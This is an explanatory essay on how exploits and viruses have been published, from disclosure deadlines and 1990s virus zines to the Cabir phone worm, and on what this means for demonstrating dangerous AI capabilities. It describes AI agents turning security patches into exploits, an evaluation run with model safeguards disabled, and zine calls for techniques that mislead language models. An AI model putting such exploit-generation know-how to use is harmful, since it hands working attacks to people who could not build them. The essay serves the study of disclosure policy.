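# Public Demonstrations of Viruses and Exploits, and Their Lessons for Demonstrating Dangerous AI Capabilities

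## What a demonstration reveals, and to whom

A public demonstration of a computer attack shows, through an article, talk, video or working code, that the attack is possible. Hobbyists and professional security researchers have done this since the late 1980s. Some published viruses, programs that copy themselves into other files, to prove their skill to one another. Others published ways to break into widely used software to warn its users or push its maker to fix it. Other people later used some of this code in real attacks, and people in computer security still argue about how much to publish and when.

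Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, and the outside groups that test their models, now face a similar decision when they find that a model can break into computers or help cause other serious harm. They can publish everything, publish part of it, or keep quiet. The argument over disclosing software flaws is older, and it is easiest to follow through the history of a single flaw.

### The life of a vulnerability

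Suppose a free program for viewing scanned documents runs on two million computers. Each document file includes a page count, which the program doesn't check. A researcher discovers that a false page count makes the program write data into memory it shouldn't change. This is a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner forbids. It is also a zero-day as long as no fix exists.

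The researcher first builds a file that crashes the viewer, and two weeks later has a second file that takes control of any computer on which someone opens it. The second file is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Both files are proofs of concept, a loose term for code written to show that an attack is possible. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues), a study based on interviews with 16 people who write such code, uses the term for everything from a simple crash to a weaponized exploit, which works reliably in real attacks. Two researchers who each say they released a proof of concept can therefore have given away very different things.

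The researcher must decide whom to tell. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes all details, often with an exploit, whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The agreement to stay silent until then is called an embargo. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as the de facto practice. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) lists deadlines of 45 days for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, and 90 days for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters. If the maker has a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A researcher can also report privately and leave publication to the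 maker, in which case the public may never hear of the flaw. Some researchers turned to full disclosure because makers ignored or hid such reports.

Coordinated disclosure determines when a vulnerability is announced, but not how much the researcher publishes about it. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that the joint announcement typically omits critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow attackers down. Other researchers do publish the exploit once the deadline has passed.

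Suppose the viewer's maker accepts a 90-day embargo and releases a corrected version on day 60, with a public warning. Some computers update overnight, some after weeks and some never. On day 63 a criminal group starts mailing files that exploit the old version. The exploit is now in the wild, meaning that it is being used against computers whose owners did not agree to it. If those files had appeared on day 40, the embargo would have lost its purpose. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises everyone involved to end an embargo at once when they see attacks, and to publish whatever guidance they have.

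CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) reduces this history to six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have the fix in place, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. Of the fifteen possible pairs of events, three can happen in only one order, since a maker cannot fix an unknown flaw and users cannot install a fix that does not exist. For the other twelve, CERT/CC states which event should come first. Its top preference is for users to have the fix in place before the public learns of the flaw. This is rarely achievable, because most users have to install the fix themselves and must hear about it to do so. CERT/CC also prefers that a fix be ready before an exploit becomes public, because a public exploit lets people attack "even if they lack exploit development skills".

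### Why a released fix does not end the danger

Many computers go without a fix long after its release, even when attackers have already used the flaw. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that in 2025 organizations completely fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of such flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. CERT/CC's *Deployment* gives several reasons for such delays. Companies test a fix before they trust it on important machines, and a fix can be held up in a chain of suppliers. Some owners never hear of the fix or do not know how to install it, and others knowingly accept the risk.

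The fix also reveals the flaw. Nothing in the old version of the viewer marks the page count as a weak spot, but the new version checks it, so anyone who compares the two can see where the flaw was and what kind of file would trigger it. This is called patch comparison, and attackers can do it without help from the researcher who found the flaw.

In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automated the process of turning a fix into an exploit for one common type of flaw, the missing check on input. Their method found the check that a fix had added and computed an input that would fail it, since such an input would probably be an exploit for the old version. It worked on all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within minutes. At the time, 80% of computers took about 24 hours just to ask Microsoft's update service for a new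 fix, while worms such as Slammer had shown that self-spreading code could reach most vulnerable machines in minutes. The sample was small, and the method did not cover flaws that makers fixed without adding a check.

Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so outsiders can often study a fix before users get a warning. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities with a fix on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In 97.1% of cases, programmers had added the fix to the code before the vulnerability was officially published, with a median gap of 18 days.

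AI has made the comparison easier. In November 2026, Laurente-Ticong reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had uncovered an AI framework built for this purpose. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day disclosure deadline rests on outdated assumptions, including that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process run by people who trust each other, despite the speed of AI.

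### Four levels of detail

A demonstration can show that something is possible, explain roughly how it works, give the full method, or provide a ready-to-use tool. Each level of disclosure is useful to different people.

For the document viewer, the first level would be a notice saying only that a serious flaw exists. Project Zero issues such notices about real products. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) reports that the team now names the maker, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. An office that relies on the viewer could plan time for an urgent update. Only attackers who can search the whole program themselves would gain much.

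A hint that the flaw concerns page counts would shrink that search to a small part of the code. Such hints used to be of little use without skill and patience. In August 2026 the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy repaired a flaw in cohttp, open-source software for running web servers, and within minutes of posting the proposed fix saw strangers probing a live server for that flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) adds that AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, could find the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. Attackers who had heard a rumour could therefore have started before the fix was public. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), concluded that open-source projects need new ways of handling embargoes. Madhavapeddy's experience with one flaw cannot show how often a rumour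 is enough to find an exploit.

A full written account of the method would let a skilled exploit writer attack the viewer within days, and would let the makers of similar viewers check their own code for the same mistake. But fewer defenders can use such an account than one might expect. In *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, from Johannes Kepler University Linz, a specialist in protecting systems admits lacking the skill to build an exploit even from a detailed description, and says that many developers on the defending side lack it too.

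These defenders want the working exploit so they can run it against their own machines to see whether the flaw is still open. A failed attempt doesn't prove the flaw is gone, since other protections may have stopped the exploit. People who could never have written the exploit want it so they can break into other people's machines. One of the exploit writers whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed described the ideal as a program that gives the user complete control of a computer after they type in its address.

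*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses a parallel case in text-generating AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news articles and product reviews. Fearing mass-produced fakes, the company at first withheld the weights of the larger versions, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. The team published the code and the means of rebuilding the training data, gave the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone some months later.

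A newspaper or a social media company could learn from the announcement alone that machine-written news was coming, and a propaganda agency could learn that the technique was worth funding. The scientific idea behind a model is most useful to groups that already have nearly everything else they need. Code is more useful to less skilled groups, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help groups that cannot afford to train the model, and a website with a text box would help everyone else.

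Defenders can use a text generator to train a detector of machine-written text. But when the Grover team removed the generated articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they also trained the detector on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the attackers who gain most from a publication, those who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. The zone expands to include unskilled attackers when the publication provides a ready-made tool, and more capable groups when it reveals an insight that only a handful of scientists could have reached.

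A programmer can fix the viewer, unlike the text generator, by adding one check and sending the new version to every user. Criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no company can fix with an update. Even when a flaw in AI is technical, there may be nobody to notify. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a report about a weakness in all classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) trained by a very common mathematical method. The method has no owner who could repair the products built with it.

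### Two claims about publication

Critics of publication say that it gives working attacks to people who could not have built them. Few people have the skill to find a flaw and turn it into a reliable exploit, and this scarcity protects everyone who has not yet installed the fix or has none to install. A published exploit quickly removes that protection, and it cannot be withdrawn because copies remain in circulation.

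Defenders of publication reply that able attackers already know about the flaws, so silence mostly keeps the victims ignorant. Criminals and intelligence services look for flaws too, and they do not announce what they find. Proof also makes people act, on this view. A vendor can dismiss a written warning as theoretical, and a manager can put off an update for months, but both find it harder after watching the attack work. People who build defences also learn from real exploits which parts of a system are brittle. The Grover team applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that malicious actors would easily build a model like Grover anyway and that defenders needed to study one.

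The two camps are largely talking about different attackers, so both can be right about the same publication. A foreign intelligence service may learn nothing from it, while a thousand teenagers get an attack they can use. The camps still disagree about how many attackers of each kind there are, how much damage each would do, and how many makers and users would have acted without proof.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying conclusions about publication from one field to another. They argue that publication often helps defenders in software because fixes are complete and easy to make and distribute. They tentatively suggest that publishing AI research will more often help attackers, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change. Their examples date from 2020, before AI models could write exploits. Software makers can partly counter that form of misuse with ordinary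 fixes.

### The comparison with no publication

Working out how many attacks a publication caused or prevented requires an estimate of how many would have happened without it, as well as a count of those that followed. Suppose the researcher publishes the viewer exploit and criminals break into 1,000 computers over the next month. If they would have broken into 700 anyway, using an exploit derived from the fix, publication caused 300 more break-ins. If they would have broken into 1,500, because fewer owners would have hurried to install the fix, publication prevented 500.

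The same comparison defines uplift, which is how much a tool or publication raises a person's ability to cause harm above what they could do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that attackers would have acquired without the publication, whether by discovering it themselves, getting it from other attackers, or reading it in someone else's publication. They exclude the last route from the decision whether to publish. If every researcher reasons that a rival will publish soon, all of them publish, and each can say that doing so made no difference. A researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

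How much a demonstration helps defenders also depends on what they already know. A warning adds little if the maker already knew of the problem, and a great deal if nobody was looking for it. The extra damage from releasing an exploit depends on how soon attackers would have had it anyway. If they would have had it within a week, most of the extra damage occurs in that week, but if they would never have built it, the extra damage can continue for years.

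### Evaluations and demonstrations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. A dangerous capability demonstration publicly shows, through a report, video, code or example, that a model can do so. A developer can run an evaluation and keep the result private, and someone else can post a striking video of a single success without having tested how often the model fails.

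*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of this kind, in which AI agents attempted 100 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 53 open-source projects. For each task, the agent received the old and fixed versions of a program as distributed to users, without readable source code or a description of the flaw. The test scored recovering the vulnerability and exploiting a flaw separately. To recover the vulnerability, an agent had to produce an input that triggered it in the old version but not in the fixed one. To exploit a flaw, it had to read a secret from a separate test machine running the old version. The researchers checked the records by hand to reject successes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, recovered 88% of the vulnerabilities and completed exploits on 20% of the tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 reached 85% and 6%, and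 Kimi Code with Kimi K3 reached 64% and 0%. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, under special access programs, so the figures measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Publishing those percentages shows that something is possible, which is the first level of demonstration. Describing how the successful agents did the work would belong to the second level. Releasing the working exploits would give people tools ready to use against anyone still running the old versions. The same evaluation can support any of these demonstrations, depending on what the researchers choose to release.

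Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much a released fix helps an attacker. They ran Codex on 20 of the tasks, both with and without the fixed version of the program. It completed exploits on two tasks without the fix and on five with it. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate of the uplift, but the researchers could observe what happened both with and without the added information, which nobody can do for an exploit already released to the world.

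## Virus-writing groups and their zines, 1988 to today

Hobbyists who write computer viruses have produced the longest record of what happens after people publish attack code. Since the late 1980s, they have formed groups, traded viruses and published source code (the text a programmer writes to create a program) in zines, which are magazines that hobbyists make for each other, here usually as text files. Many of them said they never wanted their viruses to reach strangers' computers, but some of the viruses did.

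### Bulgaria, 1988 to 1991

In autumn 1988 two men walked into the office of a Bulgarian computer magazine and said they had found a virus. It was Vienna, which had probably come from abroad on a pirated disk. Vesselin Bontchev, who wrote for the magazine and later ran an antivirus laboratory in Sofia, was disappointed by how crude it was. Other programmers got copies and competed to shorten it, cutting it from 648 bytes to 348 without losing any function. When Bontchev told a friend that one common kind of program file looked much harder to infect, the friend took this as a challenge, wrote a virus that infected such files, and then lost interest.

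Teodor Prevalsky, another friend, was fascinated by artificial life. He wrote a virus, then a program to block it, then a better virus to get past the program, and kept going until he had about 50 versions. He took care that none of them destroyed data. But he shared his computer with several people, and although he warned them, he didn't clean up after his experiments, so they unknowingly carried infected files away. About a dozen versions spread, some of them to Western Europe and the United States, where a few frightened users wiped their own disks.

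A Bulgarian who signed his work Dark Avenger released viruses on purpose. His first, in spring 1989, infected a program whenever someone opened or copied it, so a single scan with an out-of-date virus scanner could infect every program on the machine. It also overwrote random spots on the disk, slowly enough that victims' backups often contained damaged files too. The antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee estimated that Bulgarian viruses, mostly this one, caused about a tenth of all infections in the United States. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* quotes Bontchev's view that other Bulgarian writers seemed "just irresponsible", while Dark Avenger was a "techno-path" who took pleasure in destroying data. Dark Avenger replied to such criticism with viruses that named Bontchev as their author.

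Around 1990 a computer science student in Sofia opened the Virus eXchange, a bulletin board that people dialled into by telephone to swap files and messages. Anyone who uploaded a new virus could download the whole collection of about 300 viruses, under a false name and without giving a reason. The board already had so many that writing a new virus was easier than finding one it lacked, and at least one Bulgarian wrote one to gain access. A virus from California appeared on the board and turned up a few weeks later at the Technical University in Sofia.

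The board also offered source code for dozens of viruses. In early 1991 Bontchev considered this more dangerous than the live viruses, because scanners could already detect those, but anyone with the source could make a new variant. By then people had made more than a hundred variants of four viruses whose source was public, and these variants made up about a fifth of all known viruses. Yet he ranked easy access to such information last among the reasons for virus writing in Bulgaria. Good programmers there could work out the techniques themselves, and most of their viruses were original. He put more weight on idle talent, poor pay, rampant software piracy and the lack of any law against it.

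These judgements are compatible because they concern different people. Published source code did little for Dark Avenger, who invented new methods, while it greatly helped imitators who could edit a virus but not design one. Shevlane and Dafoe expect people like these imitators to gain the most from a publication. The number of variants is still a poor measure of damage, because many variants hardly spread.

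### 40Hex, NuKE and 29A

Dibbell (1995), in *Viruses Are Good for You*, describes how virus writing took hold in New York through Hellraiser, a former graffiti writer. In late 1990 his computer caught the Jerusalem virus from a pirated program, and he saw that a virus could spread his name around the world. He couldn't afford to call the bulletin board in Sofia, so he spent weeks studying his copy of Jerusalem. His first virus was Jerusalem with a few characters replaced by his old graffiti name, Skism. He infected as many computers as he could and was very proud when antivirus literature listed "Skism-1".

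Hellraiser then founded a group, which later merged with another to become Phalcon/Skism. In March 1991 the group published the first issue of *40Hex*, named after the function that viruses used to copy themselves. The zine mixed programming lessons and gossip with source code that readers could compile into working programs. Rival groups soon followed, including TridenT in Europe and NuKE, which had members in Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Taiwan and published its own *Info Journal*. Dibbell cites rough estimates of up to 200 virus exchange boards by 1995, compared with a handful a few years before. After antivirus researchers refused him access to their collections, Mark Ludwig, a physicist in Arizona, offered $25 for every virus people sent him. He then published a book with the annotated source code of four viruses he had written himself.

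Writers worked under pseudonyms, so their reputations depended on their code. Members could tell original techniques from copied ones by reading the source, and they valued the original ones more. They dedicated viruses to friends and girlfriends, and groups used them to mark their territory. Some also used viruses to take revenge. According to *Notes from the virus Underground* (Neely, 1999), a virus named ColdApe made its victims' computers send obscene emails to Nick FitzGerald, an editor at the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*, after he publicly called one writer's programming pathetic. FitzGerald said that dealing with it took hundreds of hours.

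Virus writers earned particular credit for being first on a new kind of machine. 29A, an international group that formed in the mid-1990s, named itself after 666 written in base 16. Martin (2008), in *29A folds*, credits the group with the first virus for 64-bit Windows, the first for the handheld system Windows CE, and Cabir, the first worm to spread between mobile phones. A virus for a system with few users can infect few machines, so these programs were worth more to their writers as demonstrations than as attacks. In 2008 VirusBuster, apparently the last active member, closed the group and thanked everyone who had worked to make it "the best one".

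### Phrack and the exploit writers

Phrack, founded in 1985, is older than any of these zines and served a different crowd. Its name combines hacking with phreaking, the manipulation of telephone lines, usually to get free calls. Its contributors mostly wrote about how to break into systems, while virus writers were interested in programs that copied themselves. In Route Fifty's *Profiler analyzes the enemy* (1999), Sarah Gordon, an antivirus researcher who interviewed virus writers throughout the 1990s, calls them and hackers "two very distinct communities with different skill sets".

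*Phrack*'s best-known technical article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" (1996), explained how to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. Robert Morris had already used the method in 1988 in a worm that spread across the early internet. But Skyper, a former *Phrack* editor, recalled on the podcast *Darknet Diaries* having to piece the method together from library books and news reports about Morris. After the article, Skyper said, "it was all clear immediately".

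Skyper argues that governments would have exploited these holes anyway, and compares Phrack's writers to the people who first tested cars for safety while carmakers tried to stop them. TMZ, a current editor, says in the same interview that before the article, probably only governments and similar groups knew the technique. If so, the article spread the method to a very large number of people beyond the most capable attackers, who already knew it. Its readers also included the people who later made a living finding and fixing such flaws. Skyper says that the article set off a race to review source code for these flaws, and that software makers and hackers only slowly learned to work together.

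He also credits a Phrack article with showing how easily anyone can jam satellite navigation signals, and says that cheap jammers were on sale about two years later. He offers no evidence that their makers had read the article.

Some hackers also opposed publication. Around 2000 the Anti-Security Movement objected that security companies were selling discoveries hackers had shared for free. Its radical wing, the Phrack High Council, attacked Phrack's servers and sent out fake calls for articles. According to Rhysider, they wanted Phrack to publish no hacking articles at all, or only ones that would hurt security professionals. Skyper says they wanted to keep the secrets for their own use, a motive that defenders of publication have long suspected in their opponents.

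### Writing a virus and releasing it

Many virus writers distinguished between writing a virus and releasing it, as did American law. It was legal to write a virus, but a crime to deliberately spread it to people who didn't know about it.

Mike Ellison, who wrote for Phalcon/Skism as Stormbringer, never let a live virus leave his machine. But he published the source of his viruses in 40Hex, and he believed the only other working copies were in antivirus laboratories. In 1994, as Neely recounts, a stranger asked him for help. Someone had compiled the source of Key Kapture II, a virus that recorded everything the user typed, and put it on the stranger's computer, where the recordings had nearly filled the disk. Ellison helped him remove it over the telephone. The man's kindness made Ellison feel worse, and Ellison left the group the next day. He had not expected "some random loser" to compile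 his code and infect people with it. Ellison still thinks there is nothing wrong with writing a virus, but he calls it negligent to let someone else spread it.

Even if Ellison had published nothing, the attacker might still have used another virus from the same zine on that computer. The result would have been different only if 40Hex and its rivals had all stopped printing source code that readers could compile.

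Other virus writers reacted differently when they learned that their viruses had spread. Spooky, a 17-year-old in the CodeBreakers group, quit in 1999 after learning from his virus's logs that it had infected the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield. RAiD, of the group SLAM, had written a virus that could wipe a victim's hard drive at random. He asked one of his victims on a public forum whether it wasn't "kewl". When asked whether he wanted to apologize, he said he was proud of it.

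Some virus writers got credit without releasing their viruses. Gordon (1999) says in *Virus Writers* that they sent new viruses only to antivirus researchers, to show that they could write a proof of concept without giving it to the public. Years earlier, a programmer in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, had written viruses only for himself. After two escaped, he gave the rest to researchers so that scanners could detect them if they escaped too. Other Bulgarian writers saw the researchers as the people best qualified to judge their work, and many were satisfied once an antivirus program listed their virus. Neely found that a writer in the United States could boast when a new release of Norton AntiVirus included a remedy for his latest virus.

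This looks like coordinated disclosure, but there is less to repair, because a virus doesn't need a flaw in anyone's software. It can spread by doing things that any program may do. In a later part of the same series, Gordon quotes David Chess of IBM, who conceded that publishing an exploit might be a valid last resort against a maker who ignores a flaw, but said that viruses "don't go away when you just fix a bug". Antivirus makers can only update their scanners to recognize each virus, and users must then install the update.

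Opic, another of the CodeBreakers, did target a specific weakness. His virus Caligula looked for the file holding a user's secret key for PGP, a popular encryption program, and sent him a copy. He told Neely that people had published papers about the problem and "no one did anything about it until I illustrated the point". Gordon replied that there were more responsible ways to get something fixed than posting it where everyone could exploit it. She also argued that anyone who wants to show a software maker a weakness can leave out the code that makes a virus copy itself. Opic could have proved the same point about PGP by running Caligula on a single computer of his own.

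### Gordon's studies of virus writers

Newspapers and antivirus companies often described virus writers as sociopaths. Gordon set out to check this in her 1994 study, *The Generic Virus Writer*. She sent a questionnaire to 47 virus writers she knew of and distributed it on underground boards in several countries. Of the 64 people who responded, 18 completed it, 43 agreed to talk but not to fill it in, and three sent hostile replies. She interviewed some writers in person and others by telephone, email or online chat, sometimes through an anonymous connection so that she couldn't trace them.

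The questionnaire asked about family, friends and work, and included short puzzles and a well-known moral dilemma in which a man must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Gordon used each person's reasoning, rather than their decision, to place them on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from avoiding punishment, through respect for society's rules, to principles that people choose for themselves.

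She then described four people, all of whose viruses others had found in the wild:

- A 16-year-old schoolboy had written about twenty viruses, of which three or four had spread. He disliked destructive code and felt "almost sorry" for the people infected. His moral reasoning was at an early stage.
- An 18-year-old student had read Kant and Mill, wrote viruses for zines, and reasoned slightly above the average for his age.
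- An employed adult called virus writing pointless but went on distributing viruses, which he pointed out was not illegal. He reasoned at a lower stage than the adults Gordon used for comparison, who had never written a virus.
- A former writer, also a student, had quit because he was bored and short of time. Boasting without substance annoyed him so much that he had traced the origins of a rival's code in order to expose him. His advice for stopping virus writing was to "demystify" it.

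Gordon concluded that there is no typical virus writer, and that most of the young ones were morally normal for their age. Almost all were male. The study is small and its participants chose to take part. Gordon couldn't confirm that everyone who answered had written a virus, and she warned that we can't tell how people will act from their answers about an imaginary theft. In later work she checked people's accounts with their families and friends. By 1999, according to Route Fifty, she had investigated about 100 people.

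If the young writers were normal, they should grow out of writing viruses, as most teenagers grow out of petty delinquency. Gordon called this ageing out and followed her subjects to see whether it happened. Two years later, the student had stopped after a victim of one of his viruses confronted him, and the former writer had not started again. The schoolboy now told his friends that writing viruses was wrong, but he had begun distributing them. The adult was still distributing them too. In her 1999 presentation *Viruses in the Information Age*, Gordon added that new writers were no longer all so young. The average age in one well-known group was 23, and its oldest member was 33.

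The hobby didn't shrink much as virus writers aged out, because new teenagers replaced them. Gordon thought this was why she kept hearing the same justifications. Writers told her that they were doing research, that information should be free, that nobody had to download their viruses, and that antivirus companies needed them. She replied to the last of these that store detectives need shoplifters too. The Independent's *A virus is not always the product of a sick mind* quotes another justification she heard, "we do this because someone said we were not capable of doing it". Gordon found that in the early days a few antivirus researchers had provoked this by declaring virus writers too stupid to manage some trick, which a new virus then attempted. One active writer told her that anyone who claimed to write viruses for education was lying, that he had once told this lie himself, and that for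 him it was a hobby like collecting stamps.

### How many viruses spread

Most of the viruses that antivirus researchers collected never became a problem for the public. In October 1993, according to Gordon, people had reported 71 of about 3,200 known viruses spreading in the wild, or roughly 2%. By May 1999, the figures were about 150 out of 30,000, or 0.5%.

The earlier figure comes from Gordon's 1999 article, but the figure's date is uncertain. Her notes cite a 1994 report from the antivirus company Sophos and the November 1993 edition of the WildList, a regular tally of viruses found in the wild. Her 1994 study already puts the number in the wild at about 150, out of up to 4,500 known. That share, about 3%, is still very small, but by these figures the number of spreading viruses didn't grow between 1994 and 1999.

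The share of known viruses found in the wild was small partly because some viruses failed to spread after their writers released them. The Bulgarian who answered Bontchev's challenge gave out the source of his virus, but it hardly spread because it infected only files on the drive in use. The count also gives every virus the same weight. Melissa, which mailed itself to the first fifty addresses in a victim's address book in 1999, reached hundreds of thousands of computers but is one entry among 150. The thousands of viruses that never spread still made work for defenders, since antivirus makers had to add them to their scanners just in case. They also used the larger number, of all known viruses, in their advertising. Neely quotes a product page on which McAfee warned of over 40,000 known viruses, when the WildList for July 1999 had 132.

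### Engines and kits

Shared tools let people with less skill make viruses. In 1992 Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that other writers could attach to their own viruses. Scanners at the time usually recognized a virus by a fixed sequence of bytes, and the engine changed that sequence in each new copy. The Christian Science Monitor reported that he posted it on several bulletin boards with instructions and a Bulgarian telephone number for technical support, which nobody answered. He called the engine "far from perfect" but "good enough to show the idea". An article could also have shown the idea, but the engine let other virus writers use it without understanding it.

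A person still had to write a virus before disguising it. NuKE's Virus Creation Laboratory, released the same year, automated the writing too. The user picked features from menus, and the program produced the virus. Phalcon/Skism also had a generator. In the mid-1990s, one virus writer suggested putting such a program on a web page, where visitors would choose settings and get a finished virus.

The best-known product of a kit is the Anna Kournikova worm of February 2001. It arrived by email as what looked like a picture of the tennis player, and opening it sent copies to everyone in the recipient's address book. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old in the Netherlands, made and sent it with a worm kit that a programmer in Argentina had written and put online. De Wit turned himself in, and a Dutch court sentenced him to community service. The kit's author had never seen the worm, and de Wit added little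 beyond the tennis player's name. The case therefore separates the roles of author and sender more clearly than Ellison's, in which the author had at least written the virus that did the damage.

It is harder to tell how much of Melissa came from published code. The CodeBreakers said that David Smith, whom police arrested over the virus, had assembled it from two older ones. One was by VicodinES, a retired member of the group who had offered it for download on his website. The group had an interest in saying this, because investigators at first suspected VicodinES and, when Neely wrote, had not said whether VicodinES and Smith were the same person.

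Antivirus makers learned from these publications too. They searched every new issue of 40Hex for what Dibbell calls "a peek inside the mind of the enemy", and *Virus Bulletin* published articles on Cabir and the other 29A firsts. A popular kit also helped them, because a scanner that recognized the kit's typical output could catch viruses nobody had seen before. Rob Rosenberger, who ran a website about virus hoaxes, told Neely that the few virus writers working at the state of the art "make the world more secure" by forcing antivirus makers to improve.

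That is true only if somebody else would soon have used the technique in an attack. Otherwise the writers forced antivirus makers to defend against a threat that the writers had created. Somebody else probably would have used the simple tricks, which Bulgarian teenagers kept rediscovering. This is much less clear for the Mutation Engine, since its purpose was to defeat the scanners that people were using.

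### tmp.0ut, and what the zines make of AI

The hobby outlived 29A. tmp.0ut, a newer zine, publishes virus techniques for Linux and related systems in plain text with ASCII art, like its predecessors. *Underground worlds* (s01den, 2020), in the first volume, compares virus writers with skateboarders and graffiti crews, who also use things in ways their makers didn't intend. s01den regrets that outsiders rarely imagine anyone designing malicious software without wanting to spread it. Hellraiser had also compared virus writing to graffiti, but to make the opposite point, since a name on a wall is there for strangers to see.

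The editors do set some limits. tmp.0ut's *Volume 5 Call For Papers*, with a deadline of May 1, 2026, asks for viruses and other attack techniques but refuses "any executable binaries" (ready-to-run programs). The ban keeps readers from infecting themselves by accident, but it wouldn't have protected the man with Key Kapture II on his computer, because his attacker started from source code.

Phrack marked its 40th anniversary with an issue in August 2025. In Phrack's *Introduction* (2025), the staff disclaim responsibility for the "entirely stupid (or illegal)" things readers may do with its contents, and say they "will sit back and watch". In *The Hacker's Renaissance* (2025), from the same issue, TMZ complains that exploits now "get embargoed, not shared", and recalls a time when hackers earned respect by contributing tools, ideas or code.

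In their introduction, the staff worry that people lose sight of the fundamentals as technology hides them, but they don't mention AI. The American hacker quarterly 2600 has covered AI more. The contents list in its *Spring 2026* (2026) includes "Can AI Think?", "Vibe Hacking" and an article on checking one language model's answers against another's. tmp.0ut's editors list "AI generated filler" among the things they don't care about, and they want computer-generated art only if it is "Not AI". Contributors to the zine prove their skill with code, and a contribution written by a model would prove very little. But the editors also ask for "Anti-LLM" techniques, which mislead or break a language model that someone uses to analyse a program, much as Dark Avenger's engine did with the virus scanners of 1992.

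## Cabir: the first phone worm and the release of its source code

On June 14, 2004, the virus collector VirusBuster emailed a file called caribe.sis to the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. According to Kaspersky's *Mobile Malware Evolution*, its analysts had never seen anything like it. The file contained programs for the ARM processors in mobile phones, and a test on a Nokia the next day confirmed that it was a worm that spread between phones over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Other antivirus companies also received the file, but Kaspersky's *Five stories about Cabir, the first malware for smartphones* (2014) says most lost interest once they saw it couldn't run on Windows. The worm's author, who called himself Vallez, belonged to 29A, the group that specialized in writing the first viruses of their kind.

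Antivirus companies named the worm Cabir. 29A released the ready-to-run binary more than six months before it published the source code, so we can ask what effect each release had.

### Why it spread poorly

Cabir ran on Series 60, a version of the Symbian operating system used on many Nokia phones and some phones from other makers. It spread without exploiting any vulnerability. An infected phone looked for a Bluetooth device within about ten metres and offered it an installation file. Ferrie and Ször (2004) explain in *Cabirn Fever* that the owner then had to accept the file, dismiss a warning that the phone couldn't verify the supplier, and agree to the installation. The warning was of little use, because the phone showed it for every program that didn't come from Symbian itself.

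The way Cabir chose targets also limited its spread. It connected to the first Bluetooth device it found, even a printer or a mouse, and kept sending itself to that device. In August 2004 the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure tested it in a room shielded from radio waves. F-Secure (2004) found that an infected phone locked on to one other phone and ignored the rest until someone restarted it. A newly infected phone locked on to the phone that had infected it, so the two kept sending the worm to each other. The worm could reach a third phone without a restart only if the sender was out of range before the recipient agreed to install the file, as might happen when two people pass in a busy street.

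The worm didn't delete or steal anything, but it blocked other uses of Bluetooth and drained the battery in two or three hours. Vallez had considered spreading it by MMS, the picture messages that phones can send over any distance, but one of his objections was that "We are spending the money of the phone". Kaspersky takes this to mean that he didn't want to cost anyone money. Comments in his source code name trains and restaurants as places where the worm would spread, though, so he did expect strangers to catch it.

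People who refused the file immediately got the same request again, and they couldn't use the phone for anything else until they accepted it or walked away. Hypponen, who led research at F-Secure, describes in *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006) asking victims why they had clicked "yes". Many answered that they had clicked "no" first.

### Which code produced which variant

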